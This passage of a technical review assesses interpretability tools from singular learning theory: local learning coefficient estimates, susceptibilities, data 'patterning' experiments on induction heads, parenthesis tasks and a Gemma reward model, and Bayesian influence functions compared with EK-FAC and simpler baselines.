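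The objection clearly applies in some small-scale cases. In the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues used γ = 0.1 for their table of known critical points, which allows movements of up to 3.2, and they report that chains sometimes dropped into a different solution. They could recognize this and lower the step size because they knew the solutions. Nobody has a list of solutions for a language model. Hitchcock and colleagues tuned their samplers mainly by checking plots of the loss during sampling for convergence and stability. That is sensible, but a chain can also be stable in a place where the network no longer does what it learned to do.

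The LLC estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, so readers can check that rise by dividing a published estimate by nβ. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 3 means that the sampled networks were on average 0.1 nats worse than the trained one, and an estimate of 60 means that they were 2 nats worse. With a rise of 2 nats, a language model would be a different and much poorer model.

Sampling errors may also depend on what is being measured. On deep linear networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that their two preconditioned samplers systematically overestimated the coefficient at less degenerate parameters, but only mildly at more degenerate ones. This would exaggerate the difference between a simple solution and a complex one. That is better than reversing their order, but it means that one constant factor can't correct all the estimates.

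### What each method costs, and what only it can tell

The Pythia study lets us compare how much compute several measurements need on the same components. A "pass" below is one run of the network on all 128 strings. A "curvature product" multiplies the Fisher matrix by a vector and takes as much compute as several passes.

| Measurement | Work per component and checkpoint | What it gives | What it missed here |
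|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 1 pass | How much the prediction depends on the component | Roles that other components can take over |
| Gain Fisher | 4 passes | The effect of a very small ablation | The same roles, and whether the component helps or harms |
| SGLD estimate | 320 gradient steps on 8 strings each | Response to large random changes of weights | The neighbourhood of the trained model |
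| Fisher trace | 64 curvature products | Total curvature | Most differences between components |
| Count from the Fisher spectrum | 128 curvature products | Number of directions above a threshold | The growth of components in the circuit |
| Sampled LLC estimate, final checkpoint only | About 3,000 passes | Nearly the same ranking as the Fisher trace | Anything beyond curvature |

By this comparison, ablation is the better first tool when a task and a way of scoring it already exist. It takes the least compute, and with a suitable score it can show whether a component helps or harms. In the bracket circuit, for example, the last three MLPs on average push the model away from the correct closing bracket, which a loss that measures only the distance from the original predictions can't show.

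A probe also takes little compute and can identify the variable that a layer represents, but it can't show that the network uses that variable. Ji and colleagues needed interventions for that. On strings with two types of bracket, a linear probe in the study could already read the nesting depth from the untrained network, with an R² of 0.864. The model had to learn the distance to the last unmatched opener, and the probe's R² for that distance rose from 0.034 to 0.684 during training.

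Although flawed, the SGLD estimates followed something that the local measurements missed. Their slow trend over training had a partial correlation of 0.46 with the improvement of a probe for the distance to the last unmatched opener, while the Fisher trace, the count and the quartic coefficient had no comparable association. The correlation between changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.02, so the estimates could not have shown when this variable formed. Still, the result may help to explain why Hoogland and colleagues saw stage boundaries in an LLC curve that were not clear in statistics of the Hessian. Samples from beyond the quadratic region depend on how well a network withstands large disturbances. This could be worth measuring, but theorems about the limit of small ε don't explain what the measurement means.

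The LLC's main remaining advantage is that it requires less prior knowledge. A researcher can estimate it for every component on ordinary text without choosing a task, a variable or a replacement value, and then decide where to look more closely. Wang and colleagues found their multigram circuit this way, but they needed curves from the whole of training, which makes the method hard to use for anyone who has only a finished model. The computation can be modest for small networks. Carroll and colleagues needed about one TPU-hour per training run.

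The two approaches can also work together. Ji and colleagues sampled changes to the weights of one late head and recorded how its output changed. They then patched in only the part of the output change that lay in three directions representing the answer. This produced 67% as much divergence as patching in the full change, whereas random subspaces with 94 directions produced 3% to 4%. For the layer 11 MLP, the answer directions produced about 9%, roughly the same as the 8% from random subspaces with 166 directions. For the head, the analysis identified what the weight changes disturbed, but only because interventions had already established what the directions represent.

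This evidence comes from one model and one artificial task, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, and they compared the measurements on a circuit that was already known. A fairer test of the LLC as a guide to discovery would use a behaviour whose circuit is unknown. Two teams would get the same computing budget, one choosing components by LLC curves and the other by ablation, and both would have to confirm their circuits by patching on new data.

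Recent reviews don't settle whether these measurements add anything. Barez and colleagues list developmental interpretability, the study of how models learn, as one of six research orientations in their survey, and include the LLC in its mathematical appendix. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, is favourable to the programme but describes the programme's validation as preliminary and mostly limited to relatively small networks. It adds that related estimators have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model. Researchers still need to intervene on each candidate to show that the model uses it.

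## Can these tools predict how a change in training data changes a model?

Most of the evidence so far compares a measurement with something already present in a trained network. Retraining is a harder test because the prediction is made first and can turn out to be wrong. Researchers use susceptibilities to choose a change in the training data, predict what the retrained network will do differently, and only then train it.

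The prediction assumes that SGD, restarted on the new data, roughly follows the posterior, which even proponents call a hypothesis. Reweighting data would also change a network even if the theory were wrong, so a successful prediction supports these tools only if simpler ways of choosing the data would have done worse.

### From a wanted change to a set of weights

The response matrix χ records how each observable responds to each training example. (An observable is any quantity that one averages over the posterior, such as the loss on a test set.) Small changes dh in the weights of the examples change the observables by

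dμ = χ dh,

leaving out a factor of nβ. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus run this equation backwards. They fix the wanted change dμ and solve for dh. A small invented matrix shows how this works:

| Observable | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 |

Suppose we want A to fall by 1 and B to rise by 1. We can lower the weight of example 1 by 1/3 and raise the weight of example 2 by 1/3. A then changes by −2/3 − 1/3 = −1, and B by 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. Other solutions exist because adding the same amount to all three weights leaves the mix of data unchanged. The solution above has the smallest sum of squares, and it is the one the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse χ⁺ gives through dh = χ⁺dμ.

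A larger matrix splits into pairs of patterns, one in the data and one in the observables, each pair with a strength σ. To move the observables by one unit along a pattern, the data weights must move by 1/σ along the paired data pattern. A pattern with σ = 0.01 therefore needs a hundred times the change of a pattern with σ = 1. Inverting the matrix magnifies errors in its estimate in the same way. *Patterning in Practice* warns that even a good estimate of χ can have a poor pseudo-inverse.

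None of this algebra requires a singular model. It is a first-order response calculation, of the kind that Vaintrob would call thermodynamic.

### Speeding up and preventing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first applied the method to a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. Baker and colleagues had earlier found the induction circuit in this model as the second principal component of the susceptibilities. If only that component is targeted, the inversion reduces to reweighting tokens by their scores on it. Tokens that continue a repeated sequence have strongly negative scores.

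Wang and Murfet changed how much each token's loss counted in training, based on the token's score. Tokens scoring below −2 got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. Tokens with positive scores kept a weight of 1, and those in between got intermediate weights. They trained four models per setting, each from a different random seed, and used the models with a weight of 1 throughout as the control. To save computation, they scored only enough text for about 4,000 training steps and trained on it repeatedly for up to 20,000 steps, well past the point where the circuit normally forms.

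| Weight on strong induction tokens | Induction heads | Variance in the second component (one model each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none form | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Form earlier | 2.88% |
| 4 | Form earlier and score higher, often three | 2.16% |

The results went in the predicted direction, but the reweighting also had side effects. On ordinary text, the models with a weight of 0 had the highest loss and the control models the lowest. Suppressing the induction tokens also changed how the heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

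The experiment confirms that the second component picks out data that the circuit needs, which is useful because the score came from the geometry of the loss and not from a definition of induction. But the result is not very surprising. Anyone who knew what induction heads do would have expected a network to be unlikely to develop them if predicting repeated text doesn't lower its loss. The inversion also gave only a direction. Wang and Murfet chose the cut-off and the multipliers themselves, so the theory did not predict how much earlier the circuit would form.

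*Patterning* does not report a run that applied the same weights to random tokens or to tokens chosen by a simple rule. A short program could apply such a rule by finding every pair of tokens that repeats an earlier pair. Scoring the tokens by susceptibility took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the computation needed to train the model.

Two other experiments in the same paper suggest that simple rules can work well. A map of the original model's susceptibilities contains a "fin" of tokens that follow long runs of spaces. When Wang and Murfet shortened those runs in the training data, the fin lost its shape. When they inserted long runs of closing curly brackets, a similar fin appeared for brackets. They found both edits by looking at the map, without inverting anything.

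### Choosing between two algorithms

The second main experiment depends more on SLT. It uses a task from earlier work by Li and colleagues, who trained transformers to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses nests correctly. They left out of the training data all sequences that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but don't nest, such as "))((". A network can therefore fit the training data perfectly either by checking nesting or by only comparing the two counts. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned, because only the counting rule accepts them.

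Both solutions fit the data, so the posterior should favour the one with the lower learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise one coefficient more than the other. They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 sequences in 30 networks, then compared the averages for the three networks that nested best and the three that counted most consistently.

The sequences with the largest differences were of two recognizable kinds. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Giving them more weight should make the nesting solution more complex. "Almost equal" sequences have counts of opening and closing parentheses that differ by two, and their running total of opening minus closing parentheses is below zero more often than above it. Giving these more weight should make the counting solution more complex.

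Wang and Murfet generated about 18,000 sequences of the first kind and 19,000 of the second. They replaced part of the 100,000 incorrect sequences in the training set with these, in two and four copies each, then trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences | Measured change in the LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | |
| More "almost nested" | 0.004 | Rose for nesting, hardly moved for counting |
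| More "almost equal" | 0.497 | Fell for both, and more for nesting |

Both changes in accuracy were in the right direction, and the first was as large as possible, since all 100 networks learned to count. This degree of control is striking because the added examples do not themselves favour either rule, as both rules give the right answer on every one.

The explanation in terms of λ was less successful. On the "almost nested" data, the LLC moved as predicted. On the "almost equal" data, the LLC of the counting solution was predicted to rise but fell. The difference in LLC between the two solutions still shifted in favour of nesting, which fits the general principle, but it didn't happen as predicted from the susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order calculation.

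A simpler explanation covers both results. A sequence fails to nest if its running total of opening minus closing parentheses ever drops below zero. In an "almost nested" sequence, this happens only in the last two symbols. By the published recipe, an "almost equal" sequence must begin with a closing parenthesis, so its total drops below zero at the first symbol. Such drops are therefore much easier to notice in the second dataset. Networks trained on it would plausibly rely on drops more and satisfy the nesting rule more easily. Somebody who thought about the task this way could have built both datasets without a learning coefficient. Still, the susceptibilities did identify the examples first, and that would be useful on a task that nobody understands so well.

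There are also two reasons not to take the Bayesian account literally here. First, with 200,000 training examples, a difference of 1 in λ multiplies the posterior odds by 200,000, yet the original data produced some networks of each kind. A Bayesian learner would do that only if the two coefficients were almost equal or the neglected terms happened to cancel the difference. Second, the sampler's penalty was strong (γ = 500 with nβ = 100), so the measured changes may be mostly changes in ordinary curvature.

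### Debiasing a reward model

The largest test so far concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that it can be trained on human preferences. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has chosen one over the other. The chosen response is often the longer one, and reward models tend to overgeneralize from this and favor long, heavily formatted text.

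In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and Murfet, now at Resolution, worked with Elizabeth Donoway to train a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B. The training data was 74,508 preference pairs from the public Skywork dataset. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that has good and bad responses in plainer and fancier styles. The better response has the fancier style on the Easy split, the same style as the worse response on the Normal split, and the plainer style on the Hard split.

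The observables were the model's losses on the three splits, and the target was (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. Each training pair j received the weight

ρ_j = 1 + α(χ⁺dμ)_j, with α = 250.

For the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value. A second target treated five domains separately, which gave fifteen observables. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

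| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| From three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| From fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three observables, the accuracy gap between the Easy and Hard splits shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style. But it didn't get better at judging content, since accuracy rose 14.2 points on Hard and fell 14.0 on Easy. Accuracy also fell slightly on the Normal split, where style doesn't help, even though the target included a lower loss on that split.

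The fifteen-observable target allows a closer look at what the method can predict, because it asked for a different amount of change in each domain:

| Domain | Requested change | Easy accuracy | Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.0 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Chat | 1.5 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
| Safety, should refuse | 1.0 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 1.0 | −1.7 | +9.8 |

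All ten changes were in the intended direction, although those for code were within the margin of error. Their sizes bore little relation to the targets. Code had the largest target but barely changed, while mathematics had one of the smallest and changed the most. Accuracy is not the same as loss, and the model already refused correctly almost every time, but the targets were still poor quantitative predictions.

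Wang, Donoway and Murfet explain why one shouldn't expect better. At the strength they used, the first-order formula for the three-observable target prescribes a fall of about 2 nats in the Hard loss. Loss can't fall below zero, so the model would have had to start at nearly three times the 0.69 nats that guessing gives. They conclude that linear response gives a useful direction, but that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding that the theory doesn't guarantee. They also chose the target and α after trying several settings and looking at both benchmarks, so RewardBench 2 was not a fully independent check.

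The worst side effect of the three-observable target was a 44.1-point drop in Easy accuracy on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The team suspected 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one a much longer answer. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and 27.3% of them had their labels swapped. When the team reset their weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points with no loss on the Hard split. This is a good use of the method because the team could use the weights to find specific training pairs, then confirm by retraining that those pairs accounted for about two thirds of the drop.

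### Would a simpler method have done as well?

The closest published alternative is SteerRM, which uses sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to formatting and suppresses them while the reward model runs. Its best gain on the Hard split was 10.3 points in its main configuration and 13.2 when it took the features from RM-Bench samples. The second figure is the fairer comparison because patterning uses RM-Bench too. Both figures come from other reward models, so we can't tell from them which method is better. SteerRM needs no retraining, whereas patterning requires a new training run for each target, after a susceptibility computation that took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors.

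*Patterning in Practice* also tests a reweighting based only on length. In a single run, it raised Hard accuracy by 30.0 points but lowered Easy accuracy by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4. In the same comparison, patterning gained 12.2 points on Hard and lost 13.6 on Easy and 1.5 on RewardBench 2. However, the length rule was far too strong for a fair comparison. For each standard deviation by which the chosen response was longer, the length-only weights fell by 2.47, while the patterning weights fell by 0.13 on average.

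If weakening the length rule shrank all its effects in proportion, a version that gained 12.2 points on Hard would lose about 16.8 on Easy and 3.8 on RewardBench 2. The effects of retraining may not scale this way, but the estimate suggests that a tuned length rule could come much closer to patterning than the rule did in the published comparison. The team acknowledges that it didn't tune the rule, and it reports no comparison with filtering out suspicious pairs or with weights from classical influence functions.

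Length can't fully explain the weights, since its correlation with them was only −0.23 for the three-observable target and close to zero for the fifteen-observable one. Formatting seems to have had little effect on the three-observable weights, which were almost unrelated to lists or headings among pairs of similar length.

The team also retrained other models using the three-observable weights from the 9B model, without computing new susceptibilities. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only by 2.8 (standard error 1.6) for Llama 3.1 8B. Transfer within the Gemma family saves compute and suggests that the weights mostly capture something about the data and how Gemma models respond to it. The same weights would be unlikely to work in a network three times as large if their success depended on the particular singularities near one network's parameters.

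The study is, by its own account, the first to extend patterning to a practical problem. It isn't an independent replication, since two of its three authors wrote the original paper.

### Influence functions with and without a Hessian

A comparison with classical influence functions does exist for a closely related quantity. An influence function predicts how the loss on a query would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The classical formula is

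−g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_i,

where g_q and g_i are the gradients of the losses on the query and the training example, and H is the Hessian of the total training loss. In a singular model H has no inverse, so people usually add a constant γ to its diagonal, which they call damping.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces this formula with minus the covariance of the two losses over the localized posterior. This is the same calculation as a susceptibility, with the query's loss as the observable. The paper shows that the leading term of this expression is the damped classical formula, with the penalty strength γ acting as the damping.

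How much the remaining terms matter depends on the settings. For example, if the training loss behaves like w⁴ along a single direction w, and both individual losses have slope 1 in that direction, the Hessian is zero and the damped formula gives −1/γ. With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1, this is −1, but the covariance gives −0.0034, because the quartic loss holds w much closer to zero than the penalty does. The Bayesian version accounts for the singularity, which the classical one misses, so their results differ by a factor of about 300. With nβ = 200 and γ = 10,000, both give −0.0001 to within a few thousandths of a per cent. Kreer and colleagues used the second settings in their main retraining experiment, so it could hardly have detected an effect of this kind of singularity.

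The experiment used a ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million parameters, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. Kreer and colleagues retrained the network 100 times on random subsets of the images and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses on 10,000 test images. They repeated this procedure five times. The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical formula, but was about five times slower. Its correlation was slightly higher when there were few training images and slightly lower, within the margin of error, when there were many. Both methods did better than TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, and GradSim, which multiplies the two gradients.

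The lead on small datasets might come from the higher-order terms, but Kreer and colleagues say they can't rule out approximation errors in EK-FAC or some more mundane difference. They also found that the scores varied a lot between random seeds. They infer that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture the effects of single examples.

The Bayesian method did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M 100 times on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. The average correlation was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for GradSim and 0.110 for the Bayesian method, with standard deviations of around 0.11 to 0.13. The Bayesian figure was the best from a wide search over sampler settings. The researchers attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling in language models and expect better samplers to close it. That may be right, but so far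 GradSim, a plain product of gradients, has predicted retraining better than the Bayesian method in the only language model where they compared the two.

The Bayesian method is faster on larger models. EK-FAC must first fit its approximation of the Hessian, which becomes very slow as layers get wider, whereas the sampler can start immediately. For 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster on the largest Pythia models in the comparison and used the same peak memory. The advantage shrinks with more queries, because EK-FAC can reuse its fit. The Bayesian method also computes the influence of every training token on every query token in one pass, which would take too much compute with EK-FAC. The Bayesian method's accuracy on models of that size has not been measured, because retraining them many times would have taken too much compute.

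Three of the method's five developers work at Timaeus. Neither their paper nor the two on patterning reports that an outside group has repeated the retraining experiments.
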